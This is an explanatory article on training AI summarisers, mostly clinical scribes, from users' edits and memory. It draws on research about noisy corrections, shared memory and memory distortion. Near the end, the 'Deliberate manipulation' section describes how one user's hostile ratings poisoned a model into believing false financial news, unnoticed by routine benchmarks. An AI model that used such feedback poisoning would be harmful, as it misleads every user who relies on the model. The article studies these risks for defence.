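The agents' first attempts at each task are a better test of general learning. By the later tasks, their memories held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet Mistral passed only nine first attempts with corrections, compared with six without memory, and Sonnet passed 26 compared with 22. The researchers regard these results as roughly equal and suggest that each task depended on its own rule. A clinical scribe almost never summarises the same consultation twice, so it needs lessons that carry over to new cases, and this experiment found little sign of them.

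The feedback was also always right. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but place noise outside the paper's scope and leave it to other parts of Spark, such as ranking memories by trustworthiness. The agent had instructions to save each correction as a "VERIFIED RULE" and never to contradict or weaken it. This makes sense when every correction is right, but it could make a user's mistake especially persistent.

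### Wrong memories that persist

CIPHER has a similar weakness. When a user barely changes a draft, CIPHER treats the preference behind it as correct and stores that preference again with the new source. If a doctor signs ten drafts without reading them, one bad preference can become eleven entries, and deleting the original leaves ten that the tool can still retrieve.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents. A stored error affects how an agent handles its next task, and the agent then writes new memories based on that task. Someone can delete those memories too, but has to find them first. CIPHER makes this harder because it stores a vector instead of the source text, so a reader can see a preference but not which edit led to it.

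Developers also cannot rely on the model to notice the error. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered values in an agent's memory, and 80% of the wrong values remained at the end of the dialogue. Without feedback suggesting a problem, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases.

Repeatedly rewriting a memory can damage it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its lessons scored 43.2%, while one that kept the raw records of its past attempts scored 76.6%. A summarisation tool would probably do better to keep the original edits and infer preferences from them afresh than to keep rewriting its description of the user.

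Keeping the evidence also helps with repairing stored errors. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent reliably solved without memory but failed with it. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent followed, most often a wrong one. Linking each lesson to the record it came from, so the agent could check and revise it, lowered the paper's measure of such failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. According to *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), repairing a faulty memory does more to stop an error from spreading than repairing the conversation alone, and repairing both almost eliminates the spread. Correcting a stored error therefore works if somebody finds it. None of these experiments involved summarisation tools that learn from edits.

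### Memory shared across an organisation

If every user has a separate memory, a new doctor starts with an empty one and may have to repeat corrections that colleagues made months ago. An organisation can avoid this by pooling users' memories, but then one person's bad edit can reach everyone again.

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how one user's harmless exchanges with a shared agent can change other users' results. In one example, a user asks an agent that answers questions about clinical databases how many patients there were "last year", and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. Another user then asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no hint of where the interpretation came from. Across two clinical databases and a set of workplace messaging tasks, exchanges like this changed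 other users' results in 57% to 71% of test runs.

Those rates are much higher than an ordinary office should expect, because the researchers chose habits that could mislead others and paired them with related requests. They then had a language model remove personal conventions before anything entered the shared memory. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% for the messaging tasks, but only from 71% to 33% for one of the clinical databases. Removing these conventions worked less well where the memory contained program code as well as conversation.

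A more selective approach is to share methods and keep preferences private. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a memory that does this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. On web-navigation tasks, sharing raised the success rate by 4.1 percentage points when users had no experience of the website, and made almost no difference when nearly all of them had some. For a scribe, "write the dose after the drug name" might go into the shared memory, while "use bullet points" would apply to only one doctor.

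Hu and colleagues also tested a version that let agents see other users' preferences, labelled by user, with instructions not to copy them. Some agents copied them anyway. One ordered a hot milk tea for a user whose own memory specified extra ice, because another user had ordered it hot. On that set of service tasks, a model-based audit confirmed this kind of mistake in 3.5% of the failures where the agent had seen other users' preferences.

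A developer can also test a retrained model before releasing it. Shared memory lacks this safeguard, and a new entry may affect a colleague's next draft within minutes.

### Compared with retraining

Memory costs little to set up but makes every draft more expensive. In the summarisation test, CIPHER used twice as many tokens as the model without learning. Retraining costs more at the outset, including a new round of testing, but adds no text to later drafts. For a product that writes millions of notes, memory may not be cheaper.

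A developer who keeps the old weights can undo retraining by restoring them, but this discards the good edits along with the bad. Removing a single edit means training again without it. Edits stored in memory are much easier to correct individually, especially if each entry links to its source.

Neither method has clearly produced larger gains. On simulated tasks adapted from CIPHER's, Misra and colleagues used their combined loss to reduce the editing that summaries needed by more than 60%, at least roughly twice CIPHER's reduction. For emails, their largest reduction was 43%, compared with CIPHER's 73%. The comparison is rough because they used a much smaller model and 10,000 to 20,000 stored edits, while CIPHER used GPT-4 and started with no stored edits.

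The main weakness of per-user memory is that each doctor has to correct general faults separately, such as reporting symptoms that patients denied. Developers can address these faults for everyone without retraining by adding an instruction to the shared prompt, such as "check whether the patient confirmed or denied each symptom". They can test the instruction before release and remove it in seconds.

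But an instruction can only fix faults that the model is able to avoid. In earlier tests on the banking benchmark that Tablan and colleagues used, the best models solved only about 40% of tasks even with the necessary policy documents in their prompts. A scribe that mixes up the speakers in a long consultation may keep doing so whatever instructions it is given, and a better model may be the only remedy.

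## Do users find the errors and fix them correctly?

Every way of using edits depends on users noticing errors in a draft and correcting them. Filtering can remove bad edits, but it can't add corrections that no user made.

### What clinicians change

Real clinicians mostly change medical content, whereas the simulated users in the experiments by Misra and by Gao had preferences mainly about style. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the final notes kept by clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Their sample of 200 notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and contained 1,804 word-level changes (855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions). They grouped these changes into 713 edit units, each made up of the sentence or sentences that a change affected,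 and labelled each unit by what had changed.

| What changed | Share of the 713 edit units |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context | 17.8% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language and style | 7.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one unit can have several labels. They are shares of edits, so the first row doesn't mean that clinicians corrected the orders in 40% of their notes. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the table doesn't show how often users leave a draft unedited.

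The figure for style is probably too low, because that category covers only hedging and politeness. Shortening and reorganising a note had no label of their own, although Guo and colleagues describe them as one of the five main patterns in the data.

The labels don't record whether an edit was right. Sometimes the text alone makes this fairly clear, as when a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Keppra is an epilepsy drug, BID means twice a day, and "one pump" is not a plausible dose. But when a clinician deleted "EEG not done", the patient may have had the EEG (a recording of brain activity), or the clinician may have thought its absence wasn't worth mentioning. The stored draft and edited summary would be the same either way.

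### Why they change it

The same team asked 30 clinicians who use Abridge why they edit its draft notes (*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 2026). Twenty-six said they edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five wanted to add detail their specialty needs, and 25 wanted to meet billing, legal or evidential standards. Only 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. These counts show how many people raised a reason, not how many edits it explains. Nearly all the interviewees were heavy users of the tool, who may review drafts differently from colleagues who seldom use it.

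Some of the corrections they described are exactly what a developer would want. One draft said the patient had had a transplant, when it was the patient's spouse who had. Another included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy orders, because a nurse had come into the room to talk about them. In each case the clinician had been there and could fix the error.

Users make other edits for readers the model has no information about, such as insurers. An oncologist said that billing rules require much more detail about consent than doctors naturally say aloud to a patient. A neurosurgeon has to show that a patient tried a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before the insurer will approve an operation. These additions can be ungrounded, which helps explain why Jeong and colleagues found such edits in so many notes.

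The interviews also show that adding a hedge can correct an error or introduce one. One clinician complained that they had said "possibly" but the draft stated the diagnosis as definite. Putting "possibly" back makes the note match the conversation. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. That edit can make a note less certain than the doctor was. A model trained on both kinds of edit would learn to hedge more often, but would not learn when hedging is right.

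A single edit can also combine a correction with a stylistic preference. One interviewee explained that if a doctor asks whether the patient has black stool, the draft may report "black stool" as a symptom. The doctor wants "patient denies melena", using the medical word for stool blackened by bleeding. "Denies" corrects the false finding, while "melena" is the term doctors use. A patient editing the same draft might correct the finding but would have no reason to change "black stool" to "melena".

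### When the user changes nothing

Fine-tuning on edited summaries treats every untouched word as correct. But a user may leave a sentence alone because it is correct, because it is slightly wrong but the note is good enough to sign, or because they never read it.

Let $e$ be the share of statements in a draft that are wrong, and $d$ the chance that the user catches and changes a wrong one. If users never alter a correct statement, the share of untouched statements that are wrong is

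$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{untouched}) = \frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}$$

Suppose 5% of the statements in a draft are wrong. If the user catches eight errors in ten, about 1% of the untouched statements are wrong, so leaving a statement alone is meaningful evidence that it is right. If the user catches three in ten, the figure is 3.6%, hardly better than the draft. If the user signs without reading, it stays at 5%, and the developer learns nothing from the signature.

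A developer rarely knows $d$. It varies between users, and for the same user it is probably lower at the end of a long clinic than at the start. Asking users for explicit feedback does not fill the gap. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months. The organisers designed a survey specifically to find errors, but physicians completed it for only 356 notes. Nobody recorded whether the other 7,189 contained errors.

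Usage statistics are ambiguous too. O'Kane and colleagues cite several studies in which notes grew longer after clinicians started using a scribe, while the proportion of text they typed themselves fell. Either better drafts or less careful review would produce this pattern.

### Why omissions are harder to spot

Omissions may be particularly difficult to identify, according to O'Kane and colleagues, because the doctor has to remember what the note should contain and then notice that part of it is missing. A doctor who reads "severe aortic stenosis" (a narrowed heart valve) can check whether it was severe, but if the draft leaves out an allergy, nothing in the text prompts the doctor to check for one. O'Kane and colleagues add that consequential errors persisted even in controlled simulations.

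Omissions are also numerous. The review cites evidence that 44% of hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of omissions could cause major harm, meaning a change to the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. A hallucination is therefore more likely to cause major harm than an omission, but hallucinations are rarer. At the review's rates (1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted), a 40-sentence draft note from a 200-sentence conversation would contain on average about 0.6 hallucinations, 0.26 of them serious, and about seven omissions, 1.2 of them serious. With these lengths, serious omissions would be more than four times as common as serious hallucinations.

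Users notice some errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians left 147 sets of mostly positive comments on summaries of patients' charts. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, though one summary described a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis as "severe". The physicians could only comment on gaps they noticed, so if omissions are harder to see than other errors, the comments undercount them.

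Users will therefore fix a larger share of the false statements than of the omissions, so a retrained model may make fewer false statements but continue to leave things out. It might even leave out more, because deleting a doubtful sentence is quicker than remembering and typing a missing one.

### Correcting from memory

A user who doesn't replay the recording has to check the draft against memory, and reading the draft can alter that memory. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this with a short animated clip in which a car hits a pedestrian at a junction. Some participants saw a stop sign in the clip and others saw a yield sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) gives details of the design. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the clip and then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip itself.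 The misleading summaries named the wrong sign, an error the researchers deliberately introduced by replacing sentences in one AI-written summary with sentences from others.

Of the 328 people in the analysis, those who read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. When asked whether the scene took place by day or at night, 96.6% of answers were right, so they hadn't forgotten the clip in general.

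The 83.6% isn't a pure measure of memory, since those participants had just read the right answer. A simple model separates the two influences. Let $a$ be the share of people who give whatever answer the summary contained, and $r$ the chance that anyone else answers correctly. Then

$$a + (1-a)r = 0.836 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-a)r = 0.448$$

which gives $a \approx 0.39$ and $r \approx 0.73$. If the model is roughly right, about four in ten people took their answer from the summary. Perhaps the summary replaced what they remembered, or perhaps they had never paid attention to the sign and the summary filled the gap. For a retraining loop it makes little difference, because in both cases the user would leave the wrong sign in the text.

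*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that telling people an AI had written the summary didn't help, and that how much they trusted AI or how familiar they were with it made no difference. So a warning label above the draft is unlikely to be enough.

The timing of ordinary review may make the problem worse. In 1978, Loftus, Miller and Burns ran similar experiments on 1,242 participants, using slides of a car accident. According to SmarterArticles, misleading information distorted memory more when it came just before the memory test than when it came straight after the event. Someone editing a draft reads and judges it within the same few minutes, which is much closer to the first case.

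Most of the harm would come from errors that users miss, but a distorted memory could also lead them to make wrong edits. For example, a meeting recap might give a deadline as Friday when the team agreed on Thursday. The organiser reads and accepts the recap, and now remembers Friday. When next week's recap correctly gives the deadline as Thursday, the organiser changes it to Friday. The developer then has a preference pair in which the false version is marked as better, from a user who attended the meeting and acted in good faith.

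Doctors may be less vulnerable than the participants, who watched a cartoon accident in which they had no part. A doctor chose the questions, heard the answers and knows what usually follows from them. But a doctor may see twenty patients in a day and write up the first after seeing the last. The participants were also asked to read the summary, not to correct it. Active review seems to help somewhat. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) studied how an AI-generated police report affected 432 people who had earlier read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers write that errors in such reports can distort memory, and that two safeguards, including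 active review of the report, gave partial protection.

Feeling sure of one's memory is not a reliable defence against a tool's errors. LC and colleagues (2026) had people watch a short robbery video and write a statement with GPT's help. Among those who used GPT without special instructions, people who believed they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust its output, though their confidence in their understanding may have been justified.

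People also forget which words were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and then elaborated on them, with or without AI at each stage. They later identified the source of an idea correctly 92.4% of the time when they had worked entirely without AI, but only 37.7% of the time when the AI had supplied the idea and they had elaborated on it alone. Editing an AI draft resembles the second case. A doctor who copies last month's history into today's note may well mistake the model's sentence for their own and see no need to check it.

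### Knowledge, access and time

Reviewers can fail because they don't know the subject, can't see the source or don't have time. Developers often treat their users' expertise as a solution to all three problems, but it only addresses the first.

An experiment in radiology tested how well experts catch errors when they can see the source. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

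| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were good. When the suggestions were bad, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half wrong, even though they had the image in front of them and years of practice reading such images.

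The figures don't transfer directly to summaries. Rating a mammogram is a difficult judgement on which a second opinion is worth having, while whether a patient mentioned fish oil is a matter of fact. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI system, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. The review warns that fluent text might make people defer even more than a bare rating does, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The ranking by experience does seem likely to carry over. If very experienced editors resist wrong suggestions better than beginners do, then a sentence left unedited by a consultant is more likely to be correct than one left unedited by a trainee, and a developer who pools the two loses that information.

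Lay users and experts can correct different errors. A patient who records a visit on a phone knows where it hurts and when it started, and may judge sentences about those details better than the doctor, but can't tell whether "refractory focal epilepsy" is a fair description of their condition. In the interviews, a psychiatrist found the drafts "severely lacking" because the work depends on inferring what patients mean from what they say. Only a specialist could add those inferences, and it's debatable whether the recording supports them.

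Subject knowledge does little to help readers spot a plausible error if they haven't seen the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. One AI-written summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". This is a common reason to increase the dose, so a doctor reading only the summary would have had no cause to question it. The rater checked the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient was tolerating the drug, and that the blood test of sugar control hadn't been repeated yet.

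In some settings, the person best placed to correct a summary may never see it. The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Suppose a summary says that an applicant fled in March, when the applicant said May. The applicant would spot the error immediately, but a caseworker who uses the summary to avoid rereading a long transcript probably wouldn't, however well they know asylum law. If the applicant never sees the summary, the error stays, and a tool retrained on caseworkers' edits would treat "March" as correct. The error could also hurt the applicant if an official later compared the summary with another document and took the mismatch for a lie.

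Even a reviewer with the knowledge and access needed to check a draft can miss errors for lack of time. Clinicians in the simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing a draft. At their usual pace, the clinicians who checked statements against patients' records for Chung and colleagues would have checked about two statements in that time. Doctors can go much faster because they were in the room and remember most of what happened, but they are then relying on memory, which a draft can distort.

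These users therefore need different remedies. Linking each sentence of the summary to its source passage would help the caseworker a great deal, but it would do little for a doctor who has no time to click the link, or for a patient who can read the passage but can't judge it.

### What review does catch

Review can still help. The strongest evidence comes from notes made by speech recognition, where human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to a figure cited by O´Kane and colleagues. Reviewers probably catch fewer of a language model's mistakes, because these tend to read smoothly, whereas misrecognised speech often leaves a word that looks odd in its sentence.

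Users also know things that the model can't work out. The interviewed clinicians corrected misspelt names of uncommon chemotherapy drugs, moved their own diagnoses out of passages where the draft had attributed them to the patient, and updated histories where the draft had kept an account that the patient later revised. Several remembered asking about symptoms that the patient had denied, and added those denials when the draft left them out. Users did find these omissions, apparently because they knew which questions a good note has to cover. Much of this information was in the recording, so a model could learn from the corrections.

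Users also don't always accept what the tool offers. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting as they answered 919 patient messages with drafts available. They started from the draft in 58% of cases and from a blank page in the rest. Only 43% of the replies that started from the draft kept more than a tenth of its wording, so substantial AI text survived in about a quarter of all replies. Replies differ from summaries, though, because they call for advice that the patient's question doesn't contain.

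In one example from that study, a patient asked when to send in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting three weeks, the time the virus can remain in the stool. The clinician advised waiting until four weeks after the infection, named the test, explained what would follow if the result was high, and added some sympathy. The patient got a better answer, but almost every word had changed, for reasons that included medical judgement, knowledge of the patient's case and good manners. A developer cannot tell from the stored pair which change was made for which reason.

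## Do mistakes in the corrections cancel out?

If users' mistakes are random, they should cancel out over many thousands of edits, even when the developer cannot tell good edits from bad ones. For example, if one user wrongly deletes a word and another wrongly adds it, the two edits push the model in opposite directions, so the true corrections should have more influence overall. The mistakes don't cancel out when many users make the same one, or when someone makes false edits on purpose.

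### What random mistakes cost

Developers who train on preference pairs assume that the edited summary is better than the draft. Suppose that in a share $e$ of the pairs the user actually made the summary worse, and that these pairs are scattered at random. Count +1 for each pair that points the right way and −1 for each that points the wrong way. The average is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

At $e = 0.2$ the average is 0.6 instead of 1, which is weaker but still points the right way. *ROPO* (2024) derives the equivalent result for DPO. If $P^*$ is the true probability that people prefer one text to another, a model trained on the noisy pairs learns $P^* + (1-2P^*)e$ instead. Subtracting one half from both gives

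$$P_{\text{noisy}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P^* - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If mistakes reverse 20% of the pairs ($e = 0.2$), a true preference of 0.9 shrinks to 0.74. The better text is still preferred overall as long as fewer than half the pairs are reversed.

More data can make up for the weaker signal. The random error in an average of $n$ pairs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so if the signal is multiplied by $1-2e$, the developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to detect it as reliably.

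| Share of pairs flipped | Remaining signal | Data needed, compared with clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | no amount is enough |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove roughly this cost for a corrected version of DPO. They assume that the flips are random, that the developer knows the flip rate, and that the old model's outputs cover the relevant ground. Their loss subtracts the expected effect of the flipped pairs:

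$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y', y) - e\,L(y, y')}{1-2e}$$

Here $L(y', y)$ is the DPO loss with the edited summary marked as better, and $L(y, y')$ is the loss with the two texts swapped. Averaged over random flips, the swapped terms cancel and the numerator equals $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$ times the clean loss, so dividing by $1-2e$ gives the clean loss.

Chowdhury and his co-authors tested the corrected version of DPO by training a small model to write positive film reviews on 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of which they had flipped. Ordinary DPO reached an average score of 0.88 out of 1, after dipping to 0.72 partway through training. The corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean pairs. The task was evidently easy enough that 10,000 pairs were sufficient even with 40% flipped.

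According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most real annotation noise has a flip rate of 5% to 20%, which would mean collecting at most about three times as much data. A scribe that handles hundreds of thousands of visits a week could easily collect that much. This is the best argument for training on edits without checking them, but the range describes annotators' labels, and users' edits may contain more or fewer mistakes.

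Mistakes in edits also cancel out less completely than mistakes in labels. A note usually has one editor, so nobody else undoes that editor's mistakes. If one doctor wrongly deletes "possible" and another wrongly adds it to a different patient's note, the two edits cancel only to the extent that the model treats the patients as alike. Some mistakes, such as a mistyped drug name, have no natural opposite that could cancel them.

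Whether mistakes cancel out in supervised fine-tuning depends on how they are spread. If nine in ten edited summaries give the right dose and the rest contain various typing errors, the right dose is still the most likely text, so a model that always writes the most likely word will get it right. A model that picks words at the rates it has learned will get the dose wrong about one time in ten.

A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate on hard notes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous examples. Suppose nine-tenths of edits are to easy notes, and users get 5% of those edits wrong and 60% of the rest. The overall error rate is only 10.5%, but on the hard notes $1-2e$ is −0.2, so training teaches the model to prefer the wrong version.

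### Mistakes that many users share

Suppose drafts say "possible pneumonia" because the doctor was unsure, and 30% of users shorten this to "pneumonia". A model fine-tuned on the edited summaries learns to write "pneumonia" in about 30% of such cases. With 100 such notes, the share shortened in the training data would typically be within nine percentage points of 30%, and with 10,000 notes, within one. More data makes the model match the users' rate more closely but does not lower that rate.

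DPO can make this worse because an untouched draft produces no training pair, so the 70% of users who kept "possible" have no influence. Unless the tool sometimes wrote "pneumonia" for similar patients and users added "possible", every relevant pair favours leaving the word out, even though only a minority of users made that mistake.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the same problem among paid raters. They suppose that a rater's judgement depends partly on their state, such as distress after hours of reading harmful content. These effects average out as the data grows if they are independent and balanced around the rater's usual judgement. But if working conditions keep pushing judgements in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the effect, even when raters never influence one another. Checking for agreement between raters doesn't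 reveal this, because their judgements shift together. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. The reasoning still applies to clinicians, who share short appointments and the same insurers' rules.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If any two of $n$ edits have a correlation of $\rho$ in their errors, the edits are worth about

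$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand edits are worth about 91, and a million are worth just under 100.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some inconsistencies depend systematically on the conditions under which people answer. It therefore disputes some developers' view that such problems are minor because training on human preferences already works well. It also argues that a more elaborate noise formula is unlikely to solve the problem, because different kinds of unreliable answer need different treatment.

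### Star ratings at eBay

Even a large number of user judgements can be of little use. In an early study of feedback in a live product, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected 148,000 star ratings of product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the same titles. The correlation between their average ratings and the users' was −0.05, effectively zero.

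The researchers then used the ratings to train a translation model. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, the model scored 28.38 before training and 28.19 afterwards. Training on shuffled ratings also gave a score of 28.19.

Training the model to copy the logged translations worked much better, but the gain came from seeing translated product titles, not from the users' ratings. Training on all the translations raised the score to 34.47, training on only the five-star ones raised it to 34.35, and training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.16. These differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

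Users may have been rating the product, its photograph or their whole purchase, and more ratings would not remove these influences. The experts' ratings were not a gold standard either, because the experts agreed only weakly with one another. In one case, users gave one star to a translated product title for bean seeds, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. The translation had left "Bean Bush" in English and moved the word "King" from one variety to another, so the low rating was arguably justified.

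Shoppers' searches and clicks were more useful than their ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues also recorded which translated titles people clicked on after a search, and rewarded the model for using the words people had searched with. The share of title words that matched the search rose to 68%, from 63% when the model copied the logged titles, and BLEU was slightly higher at 34.52. Someone looking for a bicycle lock has a reason to click on the right title, much as a doctor has a reason to fix a note.

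Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints in chats improved a model's performance on short test questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones.

### How polite users can ruin a model

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained a model on its own work and varied the judge that decided which attempts were good. The model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, handled 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Simulated users reacted in words, and each night the model trained on the attempts the judge had accepted. The score measures how well purchases matched what the users had asked for, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure averages five runs, except for the model judging alone, which completed only four.

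| What chose the training examples | Simulated users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain-spoken | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain-spoken | 41.6 |
| The model, without hearing the user | Plain-spoken | 27.0 |
| The model, after hearing the user | Plain-spoken | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no training) | Plain-spoken | 14.2 |
| A separate model that read users' reactions | Realistic, often polite | 22.5 |
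| The same, but only for clear verdicts | Realistic, often polite | 45.1 |

The five runs averaged 22.5, but two reached 55 and 57 while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night. In those three, the model failed to buy anything, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader mistook the thanks for approval. This is a shared error, because politeness makes failures look like successes and almost never the reverse.

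A later version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer genuine acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of the five runs with this version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up.

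Across 97 runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model can only produce more failures. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since all the runs start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on a reader of reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below.

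Mistakes could not average out in these runs because each run accepted at most six examples on its first night, so one bad example could account for most of what the model learned. A developer who trains on thousands of edits at a time is much safer from isolated mistakes. The task also exaggerates the damage, because the model mostly learned to finish a purchase, and a few examples of giving up could undo that.

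Judging examples accurately did not guarantee lasting gains. The four surviving runs' scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their examples were failures. This may be because they were learning from only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp does not settle on a cause. A model that used the user's comments to judge its own work peaked within a week and scored 5 on average after a year, while one trained on true outcomes still scored 61.

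A second experiment used a customer-service test in which customers could not see whether the agent had really changed their booking. They sincerely thanked the agent after failures. The reader understood their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days of training on customers' reactions, a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from solving 23% of test tasks to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, to 13%, so bad feedback doesn't explain the whole fall. The gap was wider on airline tasks, where the model trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and the one trained on customers' reactions at 2%.

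A caseworker who edits a summary without reading the file is in the same position as the customer who cannot see the booking. Interpreting the edits better cannot recover facts the editor never knew.

### Deliberate manipulation

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no special access could change a model for everyone by giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one set of tests, the researchers tried to make a model treat false financial news as true. After training on 2,000 ordinary ratings and no hostile ones, the model gave the false statement a higher probability than the true one in 27% of test questions. Adding 1,000 hostile ratings raised the figure to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the hostile ones still raised it from 32% to 73%.

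A few hundred hostile ratings had a large effect. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a developer who ran only routine benchmarks would not have noticed it.

In the last of those tests, hostile ratings made up 9% of the data, a share that should hardly matter if the flips were random. They mattered here because nearly all the feedback on the subject of the false news was false. The ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and did little to counter it. Many subjects that come up in summaries also get little feedback. Thousands of edits might deal with common blood-pressure drugs and only a handful with a rare one.

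Hilel and colleagues ran small experiments, using a single model with 7 billion parameters and a few false claims. Their ordinary ratings came from a dataset on which the model had already trained. The news tests measured which of two statements the model assigned a higher probability, which is easier to shift than what it writes in a normal answer. Companies may also have filters that would catch this. The original study used only one training method, but a 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also appears with DPO.

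### How far these results apply to edits

None of these experiments trained a summariser on users' edits, so their numbers don't apply to that case. Edits should be safer than ratings in some ways. Typing a wrong sentence takes more effort than clicking a careless star rating, so purely random mistakes are probably rarer. A developer who kept the source can also check whether it supports an edit, which isn't possible with a thumbs-up. Hospital staff who use a scribe normally have named accounts and professional duties, unlike anonymous users of a free chatbot.

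Edits are riskier than ratings in other ways. A rater can only reward text that the model has already produced, but an editor can write any sentence, and fine-tuning then teaches the model that sentence word for word. Checking edits against the source gives less protection if the same person controls both, as the organiser of a recorded meeting may. Deleting is also quicker than typing, so wrong deletions may outnumber wrong additions, and the surplus would not cancel out.

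So shared mistakes are probably the greater danger for edits in ordinary use. The remedies below differ mainly in whether they can deal with these mistakes.

### Waiting for several users to agree

A developer can train on a change only after several users have made it. If each user is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3e^2 - 2e^3$$

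At $e = 0.2$ this is about 10%, and with five users it falls to 6%. Because each note has only one editor, the developer has to count similar changes, such as adding a dose after a drug's name, across different notes.

Voting increases errors when most users are wrong. At $e = 0.6$, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Suppose two epilepsy specialists keep the word "focal" in "focal seizures", because the type of seizure affects the choice of drug, while 20 generalists delete it to save space. A vote would remove the word from the specialists' drafts too. Counting votes within each specialty would keep the word in their drafts, as long as each specialty has enough users.

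### Giving reliable users more weight

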